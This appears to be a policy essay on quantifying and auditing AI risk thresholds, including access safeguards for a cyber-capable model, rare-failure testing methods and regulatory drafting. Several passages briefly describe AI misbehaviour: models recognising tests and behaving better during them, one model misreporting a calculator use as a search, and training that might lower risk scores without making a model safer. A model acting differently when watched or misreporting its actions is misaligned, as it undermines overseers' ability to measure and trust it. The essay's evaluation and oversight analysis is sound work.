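By their own numbers, only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion on average, and public access would add about one successful attack of those kinds every 380 years. It would also add about one successful attack every three years of a third kind, which costs $500 million on average, and some of those attacks might exceed $1 billion. A model could therefore be far above the yearly limit and still seldom cause an incident large enough to count under the law.

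That reassurance depends on the July paper's very low estimate for the most sophisticated attacks, only $0.25 billion of added harm from tiers 4 and 5 together. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study, starts from large single events and combines historical cases with a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. It finds that worms could plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful exploits. If the added harm from tiers 4 and 5 were $5 billion, vetted access would let through $225 million to $450 million of it, because identity checks work worst against these attackers.

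### Which conclusions survive

According to the paper, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion of added harm a year. This is the only result the paper firmly supports, because the result holds across the whole range of baselines. The paper considers internal use clearly acceptable. It says vetted access could be sufficient, but only if independent audits confirm that the safeguards work.

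The result for public access is fairly robust, since it holds under any one of the changes above, though not under all of them together. The added harm falls to about $550 million only under three favourable assumptions combined: the $100 billion baseline, no net harm in tiers 1 and 2, and a success probability of 8.4% in tier 3. This result measures added harm relative to a world without AI. Compared with public models that never complete the simulated attack, Mythos Preview adds $18 billion a year, or $3.6 billion with the low baseline.

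The risk estimate for internal use is less certain than the authors suggest, because their multiplier of about zero is right only if nobody steals the model. If thieves published the weights, exposure would rise to the level for open weights. A 0.74% chance of this per year would add $1 billion of expected harm (0.0074 × $135.8 billion).

The result for vetted access is the weakest. Raising the tier 3 multiplier from 0.9% to 5% would take the total past $1 billion, and nobody has measured either number.

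### What an auditor would have to measure

The authors break each multiplier down into five factors:

multiplier = access × capability × volume × missed misuse + leakage

| Factor | Meaning | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The share of would-be attackers who can get in | How often false identities, front companies and intermediaries pass the checks |
| Capability | How much of the model's dangerous ability they can use | How often skilled testers get past the safeguards |
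| Volume | How much they can do with it | Limits that hold across linked accounts as well as for each one |
| Missed misuse | The share of misuse that monitoring fails to stop | How many planted test cases the monitoring catches, and how quickly |
| Leakage | Use that bypasses the controls altogether | Stolen accounts, misuse by insiders and the security of the weights |

An auditor needs these figures separately for each tier. For states, the authors put access near 1, so the multiplier of 0.09 means the other safeguards must stop more than nine tenths of the harm. But vetted users may face fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that filters on its public models block most cybersecurity work, while approved professionals get less filtering. Vetting lowers the access factor but raises the capability factor for everyone who passes, including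 impostors.

Like the IEC 61508 formula, the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the 10% of attackers who can fool the identity checks can also fool the monitoring, close to 10% of the misuse could get through instead of 1%.

The other controls don't reduce leakage, and an extra 1% of it across all tiers would add $679 million a year. That would bring the total for vetted access to $995 million, almost the entire limit. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, with help from a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks. One case isn't enough to estimate a leakage rate, but it is enough to reject an assumption of zero.

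Leakage can also grow while access is still labelled restricted. According to Mosk, Anthropic began with twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, then admitted about 150 more in June. If each organisation's leakage equalled 0.005% of the exposure under public release, the total would be 0.25% for 50 organisations and 1% for 200. This is usage drift, so an auditor would have to repeat the measurements whenever the programme expands.

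Companies have published little of this evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that NVIDIA's framework lists identity checks and caps on requests, but gives the framework 0% for showing that its containment measures are sufficient. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's specialised security model exceeded its permitted bounds in 0.07% of graded test runs, down from 5.51% for its predecessor. That rate is useful for measuring whether the model stays within its instructions, but it doesn't measure how many attackers obtain an account.

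A regulator could count every factor as 1 until it has been measured. If a company had shown only that its checks admit 1% of tier 1 attackers, the multiplier for that tier would be at least 0.01 instead of 0.001, and its added harm would be at least $264 million a year instead of $26 million. This would give the company a good reason to let auditors measure the other factors.

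## Test whether a system meets the threshold

The health service's threshold of 1 in 10 million conversations came from a single division, but showing that the service meets it takes far more work. The most direct way is to run many test conversations and count the answers that would seriously harm someone. When failures are this rare, the count will usually be zero, so testers need to know what they can conclude from that.

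### The rule of three

If a service fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n conversations without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It also gives the number of clean conversations that a threshold demands:

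| Per-use threshold | Clean conversations needed | Doctors' time to check them, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5 million hours |

Half a million hours is a year's work for about 250 doctors, so in practice another AI model has to do most of the checking. If it misses half of the dangerous answers, the tester needs twice as many conversations. If it wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000, doctors still have to review 30,000 false alarms.

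It also takes less testing to show that a system meets a looser threshold. The regulator's offset kept the threshold at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100 million, which spared the company 270 million test conversations. This gives the company a second reason to ask for an offset, and a regulator with a small testing budget may be glad to agree. But the cost of a test has no bearing on how many injuries are acceptable. A regulator that can't afford the test could keep the stricter threshold and say that nobody has yet verified that the system meets it.

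To pass reliably, a service has to be much safer than the threshold requires. A service exactly at the threshold, with an average of one failure in 10 million conversations, has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million without a failure. A service twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The tester can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test, since one failure in about 47 million conversations supports the same conclusion as none in 30 million. The tester has to set this plan before testing begins, because otherwise a company whose service only just meets the threshold could repeat the 30-million test 14 times and have a better than even chance of at least one clean result to publish.

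A test that finds some failures still doesn't determine the failure rate precisely. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs, used to check the ALE method for measuring rare failures in language models. The 95% interval for the rate is about 3.5 to 16 failures per 100,000 runs, a more than fourfold range.

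Testers need far fewer test conversations if they know which kinds can cause serious harm. In the earlier example, all of the health service's serious harms came from the 1 conversation in 1,000 that described an emergency, so the service could miss up to 1 emergency in 10,000 and still meet the threshold. Testers could show this with 30,000 test emergencies and no misses, instead of 30 million ordinary conversations. This saving depends on other conversations being harmless and on emergencies making up 1 in 1,000 conversations, and both claims need their own evidence. If the true share is 2 in 1,000, the same test shows only that serious harms are no more frequent than 1 in 5 million conversations.

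### Ask the same questions many times

Safety benchmarks usually put each question to a model once or a few times. But language models' outputs are partly random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request at first and comply on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times.

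Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing borrows from the stress tests that engineers use on electronics. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) uses 90 prompts from a benchmark of risky requests, five for each of 18 categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Four models answered every prompt 100 times at their least random setting, and 50 or 20 times at more random settings. Another language model labelled each answer. Multiplying the share of failures by the expected number of queries gives a forecast of total failures.

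On a conventional test with three answers per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989. Repetition revealed a much larger gap, whose size depends on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma, failures per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, failures per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
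| Also answers that do not clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma failed to refuse clearly in 14% of its answers but was never incoherent, while GPT-OSS was incoherent in 6%. Gemma therefore looks much worse under the second definition, and GPT-OSS looks much worse under the third. With a limit of 2 failures per 100 queries, GPT-OSS would pass under the first two definitions and fail under the third. Some of these failures would hurt nobody, because the labelling rules count a safe, academic reply to a harmful request as a failure unless it explicitly refuses.

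Only some dangerous answers lead to serious harm. If one in ten does, a threshold of 1 serious harm in 10 million conversations allows 1 dangerous answer in 1 million, and 3 million conversations without a dangerous answer are enough to verify that rate. A company that assumed one in a hundred would need only 300,000. A standard should state the assumed share next to its definition of failure, because lowering it makes the test easier to pass even if the threshold stays the same.

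The forecasts per 100,000 queries also apply only to queries like the 90 prompts. If one real query in 1,000 resembles them and the rest are harmless, Gemma's forecast of 19,504 failures would fall to about 20. Broadwater therefore treats the rates as conditional on the prompts and settings tested.

Also, 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are not equivalent to 9,000 independent trials of real use. If every answer had been safe, the rule of three would have put the average failure rate *for those prompts* below 1 in 3,000. But other prompts might fail every time, and 90 prompts without a failure show only that such prompts make up less than about 3% of the kind tested. Repeating prompts makes the estimate for each one more precise, but only testing a larger set of prompts can reduce the uncertainty about the rest.

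Generating the answers is relatively cheap. Broadwater estimates that 11,250 answers, including labelling, would cost about $0.95 per model. At that price, 30 million would cost roughly $2,500, though larger models and longer conversations could cost many times more. A person checked 100 of the labels, too few to reveal the rare labelling errors that would matter at 1 in 10 million.

### Extrapolate from the riskiest queries

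A model can come close to failing without doing so, and a tester can use this to forecast failures that the test is too small to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic and two research partners, proceed as follows:

1. They draw test queries at random from the kind that the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the *elicitation probability*, and obtain it by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's own word probabilities.
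3. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
4. They plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. They extend the line to a much smaller share, such as 1 query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries rises tenfold. In an invented case, the riskiest of 100 queries fails once in a million attempts (10^−6) and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

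| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries through the model once would almost certainly see no failure. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

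A per-use threshold concerns the average query, so knowing the risk from the worst query is not enough to test whether a system meets it. Jones and colleagues also combine the measured and forecast probabilities to estimate the chance that at least one answer in a given number fails. That chance can be converted into an average failure rate. For example, a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10 million conversations corresponds to an average of 1 failure per 10 million.

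#### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about twenty on average.

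Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful answer as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time.

The method has worked over up to three orders of magnitude. For 500 million conversations a year, that would mean starting from 500,000 test conversations and estimating a failure probability for each. This may take less work than 30 million trials without a failure, but a tenfold error is as large as the correction that the regulator's offset cancelled. The forecast can give early warning that a service will fail too often, but it isn't yet precise enough for a regulator to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 million from 1 in 1 million.

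Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. Their predictions were close, but both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, and the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast how likely the riskiest prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

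They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. The line then describes only the more ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully won't correct this.

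Their remedy is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. They also warn that this training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, for instance by making it fail later in its reply, so testers need measurements that were not used in the training.

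*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates miss real failures, while overestimates waste auditors' time. A regulator more worried about missed failures could require the forecast to be at most a tenth of the threshold. That margin would have covered most of the errors Jones and colleagues found, but not the sixtyfold one.

### Where multiplying by usage goes wrong

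Multiplying a measured failure rate by the number of conversations gives the right total number of failures only if the measured rate matches the rate in real use. The two rates can differ for several reasons.

#### Test prompts unlike real use

OpenAI has tried to remove this difference by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users held with an older model, delete the last answer and have the new model write its own. A grading model counts instances of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in the new answers to forecast how the model will behave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

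OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. The paper also compares predictions from replayed conversations with predictions from deliberately difficult prompts. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release and both methods applied, replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and difficult prompts in 54%, barely better than chance.

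The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from technical differences between the test setup and the live service. Williams and colleagues calculate that their largest error would have been about 2.5 times without those differences. On average across all 20 behaviours, the replay was no more accurate than simply assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one. It was more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, which matter most to a regulator.

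Models can also recognise tests, and may behave better during them. Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Replaying still can't show whether a system meets the health service's threshold. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even if each conversation contained only one message, that rate would be 50 times the threshold.

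#### Users who look for failures

The rule of three also applies to repeated attacks. If an attacker's request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings, not meant to trick the model, could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an attacker may need far fewer attempts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers.

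A few such people can account for most of the average failure rate. If 1 conversation in 10,000 comes from someone trying to obtain a dangerous answer, and 1% of those conversations succeed, they alone produce a rate of 1 in 1 million. That is ten times the health service's threshold, even if the system never fails anyone else. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain about three such attempts, and all of them would probably fail. Testers therefore have to measure attackers' success rate separately and multiply it by attackers' share of conversations, which may rise once word of a weakness spreads.

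#### Model updates

Thirty million clean conversations are evidence only about the version tested. If the company updates its service every month and repeats the full test each time, it needs 360 million test conversations a year, compared with 500 million real ones. A shorter test of 3 million conversations would have a 95% chance of catching an update that raised the service's rate to ten times the permitted rate, but would usually miss one that raised it to twice the permitted rate.

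A system's behaviour can change while the model's name stays the same. For the typical behaviour Williams and colleagues tracked, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, may explain part of this variation. A standard should therefore specify which changes require a new test, including changes to instructions and filters.

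#### Failures that occur together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, and a test that ignores connections between failures can be almost worthless. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined a single incident.

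Suppose the health service never fails except on one day in 1,000, when a fault makes it fail in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. Its average failure rate is exactly 1 in 10 million. A tester who holds all 30 million conversations on one day has a 999 in 1,000 chance of seeing no failures, although the chance under the rule of three is 5%. On the bad day, the same test would find about 3,000 failures.

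Spreading the test over many days helps, but the tester then has to count days as well as conversations. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 day in 1,000 is bad takes 3,000 days without a fault, or more than eight years. A company can reduce this risk more by detecting a fault quickly and withdrawing the update. If it stops the fault within an hour, most of the day's users escape harm.

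Broadwater acknowledges that conditions shared between answers could make estimates look more certain than they are. Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which specify how the probability of one event depends on another. These networks can represent a common cause, such as a faulty update, but experts find it hard to supply reliable numbers for them.

### What monitoring after release can add

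Real use soon provides more conversations than any test. At 500 million conversations a year, the health service reaches 30 million in about 22 days, with real users and the live version of the model. But if the system only just meets the threshold, about three of those users will suffer serious harm in that time.

The count of failures also has to be complete. If monitoring detects only one failure in ten, 30 million conversations without a recorded failure show only that the rate is below 1 in 1 million. Medical harm is especially easy to miss, because a user who wrongly stayed at home with chest pain may never return to the chat. An auditor can test part of the monitoring by planting known bad answers and counting how many it catches. Finding the injuries would require hospital records or follow-up surveys.

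When harms appear, the regulator needs to know how many should cause alarm. A service exactly at the threshold of 1 failure in 10 million conversations would produce three failures on average in 30 million conversations, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven failures would therefore be strong evidence that the service exceeds its threshold, while two or three would not show whether it complies.

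Monitoring makes it possible to release a service in stages. The regulator could let each stage's clean record determine how much use the next may have, as with the cap linked to demonstrated safety. With a limit of 50 serious harms a year, the permitted use is 50 times the number of clean conversations divided by three:

| Evidence so far | Clean conversations | Rate shown with 95% confidence | Permitted conversations a year |
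|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 5 million |
| First stage | 5 million | Below 1 in 1.7 million | 83 million |
| Second stage | 83 million | Below 1 in 28 million | 1.4 billion |

A service with a true failure rate of one in 10 million conversations would probably have about eight failures in the second stage. That record would support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 6 million and allow about 290 million conversations, so the service could keep growing, but more slowly. The scheme limits the harm from a bad forecast without requiring 30 million test conversations before anyone can use the service. It works only if monitoring finds nearly every failure and each new group of users resembles the last.

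Monitoring can also warn of failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use to show whether a model is getting closer to an unwanted behaviour. Williams and colleagues repeat a forecast's measurements after release, which builds a record for judging how far to trust the company's next forecast. But waiting for a failure to appear in the data would defeat the purpose of a threshold for a single catastrophe, whose risk does not grow in proportion to use.

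Access to data also limits testing. OpenAI says that outside evaluators generally can't see evidence from real use because users' conversations are private. The company's own researchers see only part of it. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models, and conversations with attached files. In a health service, excluding attachments would remove conversations in which users sent photographs of a rash.

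Outsiders who lack access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 when they used the public WildChat dataset, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Forecasts from public data are accurate enough to challenge a company's figures for common failures, but an outside auditor would need the company's own records to check failures as rare as 1 in 10 million.

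## Write the standard so that an offset can be seen

An auditor with the company's records can check whether the health service stays below 1 serious harm in 10 million conversations, but not whether that was the right threshold. Readers need the numbers behind the threshold to judge that, and after a revision they need the old numbers too. Drafters can provide both by publishing every input, recalculating the threshold one change at a time, and reopening it when use grows. The full procedure is a proposal, but parts of it are established practice in chemical regulation and safety engineering.

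### Separate the estimate from the decision

In an offset, someone corrects an estimate and changes a judgement about acceptable harm in the same revision. US regulators of toxic chemicals struggled with this mixing of estimates and judgements in the 1970s. Miranda Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) that federal agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they filled gaps in the data with different assumptions. Companies and public interest groups sued. Congress ordered a study, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book.

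The National Academies' book distinguishes *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm an exposure would cause, from *risk management*, in which officials weigh that harm against other effects and decide what to do. Its fourth chapter, *Recommendations*, warns that an assessment loses credibility if economic or political aims seem to have influenced it, and that the decision may then lose legitimacy too.

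Agencies later separated their scientific staff from their policy staff, according to Bogen, but the committee had not asked them to. It had surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that separate offices kept policy out of the assessments. Assessors also have to ask policymakers which options are under consideration before they can project exposure. The committee instead asked agencies to write down each assessment and its assumptions, have outside scientists review it, and make it available in time for the public to take part in the decision. North (1993), a member of the committee, stresses in *Issues in Risk Assessment* that most of its recommendations concerned this process.

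For the health service, estimating the number of conversations is part of the assessment, and setting the limit of 50 serious harms a year is part of risk management. The regulator could therefore publish its corrected estimate of 5 billion conversations, and the threshold of 1 in 100 million that follows from the existing limit, before proposing a new limit. It could still choose a limit of 500, but it would have to defend that choice against an alternative that was already public.

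#### Who sets the defaults

The committee accepted that no assessment can be completely free of policy. When a regulator assumes that the heaviest user it protects holds 3,000 conversations a year, it is deciding whom to protect as well as describing how people behave. Under the Red Book's approach, assessors fill gaps in the science with a *default*, an assumption they use unless scientific evidence supports another. An expert board would rule out the options that science can't support, and public officials would choose among the rest after hearing public comment.

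Bogen argues that whoever controls these defaults controls the conclusions, without having to make a political claim. In one of her examples, US regulators have assumed since the 1950s that any dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt limits based on a dose threshold. Bogen says the order cited no supporting evidence.

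For example, suppose a dose of 1,000 units gives cancer to 1 person in 10. If the risk is proportional to the dose, 1 unit gives cancer to 1 person in 10,000. If regulators instead assume that doses below 10 units are harmless, the estimated risk from 1 unit is zero. A plant that exposes its neighbours to 1 unit breaks a limit of 1 in a million under the first assumption and meets it under the second, even though the limit is the same.

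The health service's assumed share of dangerous answers that lead to serious harm is a similar default, since a lower share makes the test easier to pass. Bogen's argument is most convincing for inputs like this one, which nobody has measured. It is weaker for the amount of use, because a count can replace the assumption within months. But then whoever holds the count has the advantage, and she expects companies to keep much of their evidence private for years. A later committee of the National Academies concluded that EPA must develop principles for choosing its defaults. One suitable principle for AI would be to set a cautious default for any unmeasured input, so that a company gains by measuring it and letting others check the result.

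### Publish every input with a name beside it

A record for the health service could look like this, with invented entries:

| Input | Entry | Estimate or decision | Source or reason to publish | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk limit | 50 serious harms a year | Decision | Comparison of the service's benefits and harms | Health minister |
| Severity | Death, or an injury that needs hospital treatment; each counts as 1 | Decision | Why milder injuries don't count | Health minister |
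| Unit of use | A conversation, which ends after an hour without a message | Decision | Comparison with other units | Head of the regulator |
| Exposure assumption | 500 million conversations a year, through a public interface | Estimate | Audited count and the company's forecasts | The regulator's chief statistician |
| Safety margin | None | Decision | Why the estimates need no margin | Head of the regulator |
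| Per-use threshold | 50 ÷ (500 million × 1) = 1 in 10 million | Calculation | The formula | Anyone can check it |

A standard that also limits individual risk needs two more rows, one for that limit and one for the heavy user's conversations.

The last column records who signed each number, so that someone is responsible for defending it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, argues that AI companies are well placed to analyse risks because they know the technology best, but that public deliberation and governments should settle how much risk society accepts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) likewise calls for democratic deliberation about acceptable levels of harm to human life. The company can therefore supply the count of conversations for the record, but a minister signs the limit.

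Even when a standard requires a reason, the reason given may be a poor one. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that thresholds should be justified but did not agree on what a justification should consist of. The requirement would at least make a blank or weak entry easy to find.

#### A published death toll

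A minister may find it politically impossible to sign a document that tolerates 50 serious harms a year, some of them deaths. The Delaney Clause of 1958 avoided such a number for US food additives by forbidding approval of any additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose, which amounts to a limit of zero. For the health service, a limit of zero would give a threshold of zero, and no test, however long, could show that the service met it.

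Officials have published totals before, such as a limit of 350 fatal accidents in private flying for 2007. Leaving the total out conceals little, because anyone who knows the threshold and the amount of use can multiply them. If a government still refuses to publish the total, it could state that the limit and the assumed use have both risen tenfold. This would reveal the offset, though readers could not judge from it whether the original limit was sensible.

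How officials present the number also matters. Bogen quotes Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, who thinks quantitative assessment is the best tool for judging the size of a hazard. But Sandman warns that it will lose credibility if experts use it as an excuse to give less attention to what angers the public. A minister who presents 50 as a scientific finding risks that loss of credibility, and would do better to present it as a proposal that people can oppose.

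#### False precision

Some of these numbers will be poor. Caputo and colleagues would use quantitative estimates where they can, but they acknowledge that the error bars are unacceptably large for some risks. For those risks, they would describe a set of harmful scenarios and rank systems by how much of each scenario could come true. This method suits the risk of an engineered pandemic better than the record above does.

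For frequent harms, the regulator can record a range. If it can say only that people will hold between 300 million and 1 billion conversations, the limit of 50 gives a threshold between 1 in 6 million and 1 in 20 million, and the regulator has to say which end it chose. A single threshold of 1 in 10 million looks more precise only because it hides the uncertainty.

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, had a more basic complaint. In Bogen's account, he thought risk assessment moved a political fight into a framework that only looked technical, and that the search for better numbers could become a permanent reason to delay action on obvious harms. That criticism would apply to the record if a regulator had to complete it before acting. The Red Book makes an exception for emergencies, in which an agency acts first and submits its written assessment for review promptly afterwards. An AI standard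 needs the same exception. A regulator that learns of a faulty update to the health service shouldn't have to estimate the number of conversations next year before ordering the company to withdraw the update.

#### The safety margin

A safety margin should have its own row because a change in the margin can offset a change in another entry. Suppose the regulator expects 500 million conversations but doubles the figure to allow for error. The limit of 50 then gives a threshold of 1 in 20 million. When use reaches 1 billion, the regulator enters the correct number and drops the margin, and the threshold is still 1 in 20 million. If the earlier record had shown only "1 billion conversations", nobody could tell that the regulator had dropped the margin.

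Caputo and colleagues want larger margins where measurement is less certain and where the harm is more severe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires a margin. Ziosi and colleagues say it should cover factors such as abilities that a model gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. They find that companies often leave such margins out.

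### Change one input at a time

Every revision should come with a table that starts from the old standard, changes each input separately and then changes them all together. For the revision that raises assumed use to 5 billion and the limit to 500, it would be:

| Version | Total risk limit | Assumed use | Threshold | Expected harms a year at 5 billion conversations | Threshold if the individual limit also applies |
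|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard | 50 | 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 500 | 1 in 30 million |
| Only assumed use changes | 50 | 5 billion | 1 in 100 million | 50 | 1 in 100 million |
| Only the limit changes | 500 | 500 million | 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| Both change | 500 | 5 billion | 1 in 10 million | 500 | 1 in 30 million |

The fifth column shows the harms from a service that just meets the threshold in the fourth. A reader who sees only the first and last rows would conclude that nothing has changed. The second row shows the threshold that the company would have had to meet if the regulator had only corrected its estimate. It also shows the 450 additional harms a year that the new limit permits. The regulator's public summary should quote that row, because few people will open the table.

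The last column shows why the table should include both the separate changes and the combined one. Multiplying the two separate effects would suggest that the revised threshold is 3.3 times stricter, but it is the same as the old one. Separate effects multiply only when the formula is a simple product or quotient, not when it takes the smaller of two results or adds up several sources of exposure, as Washington's formula did for fish and water.

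A change in definition also gets a row. Suppose the regulator decides to count an injury as serious only if the patient stays in hospital overnight, and this excludes half of the harms counted so far. A limit of 50 under the new definition would then allow 100 under the old one. To keep the standard as strict as before, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 25.

Keeping a history of changes is already good practice. Ziosi and colleagues say a company's risk register should document the assumptions behind it and the changes between versions. METR's (2025) template for companies' safety frameworks includes a changelog, and Anthropic logs its own revisions. The new step is to recalculate the threshold after each change, so that readers can see the effect of each difference as well as the fact that two numbers differ.

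### Reopen the threshold when use grows

Usage drift needs no revision, so a before-and-after table can't reveal it. The standard should therefore name a level of measured use at which the regulator has to reconsider the threshold. That level has to be below the assumed use, because a revision takes time:

trigger = assumed use ÷ growth in use while a revision is under way

If use of the health service doubles every year and a revision takes six months, use will grow by a factor of about 1.4 during the revision. The regulator should therefore start the revision at 350 million conversations a year to finish it by the time use reaches 500 million. If use grew as fast as ChatGPT's messages did in the year to June 2025, the regulator would have to start at about 210 million.

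The regulator should compare the trigger with the latest month's conversations multiplied by twelve. When use is growing, the total for the past twelve months is below the current annual rate, by about 28% if use doubles in a year.

The standard also needs a default for when nobody makes a decision. The best default is to keep the total risk limit fixed and lower the threshold in proportion as use grows. At 1 billion conversations, the health service would face a threshold of 1 in 20 million. The minister could prevent this by raising the limit, but would have to do so openly and give reasons. Without such a default, anyone who prefers the looser threshold could keep it just by delaying the revision. A company that can't meet the new threshold in time could ask for a temporary exemption with an end date, like the variances in Washington and Oregon, or accept a cap on its growth.

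Other events should prompt a review of the threshold, such as a rise in the share of emergencies or a decision to publish the model's weights. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing released systems when a skilled new attacker appears, when someone finds a new way around the safeguards, or when better tools make an old model more capable. Their examples don't include growth in ordinary use, which matters less for the deliberate attacks they mainly have in mind than for bad medical advice.

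#### Gaming the unit

If the standard publishes the unit, a company knows which count to inflate. The health company could declare a conversation over after ten minutes of silence instead of an hour. If that doubled the count, harm per conversation would halve even though the advice was no better. Some experts in the Oxford survey raised a similar worry about thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, which they considered easy to game.

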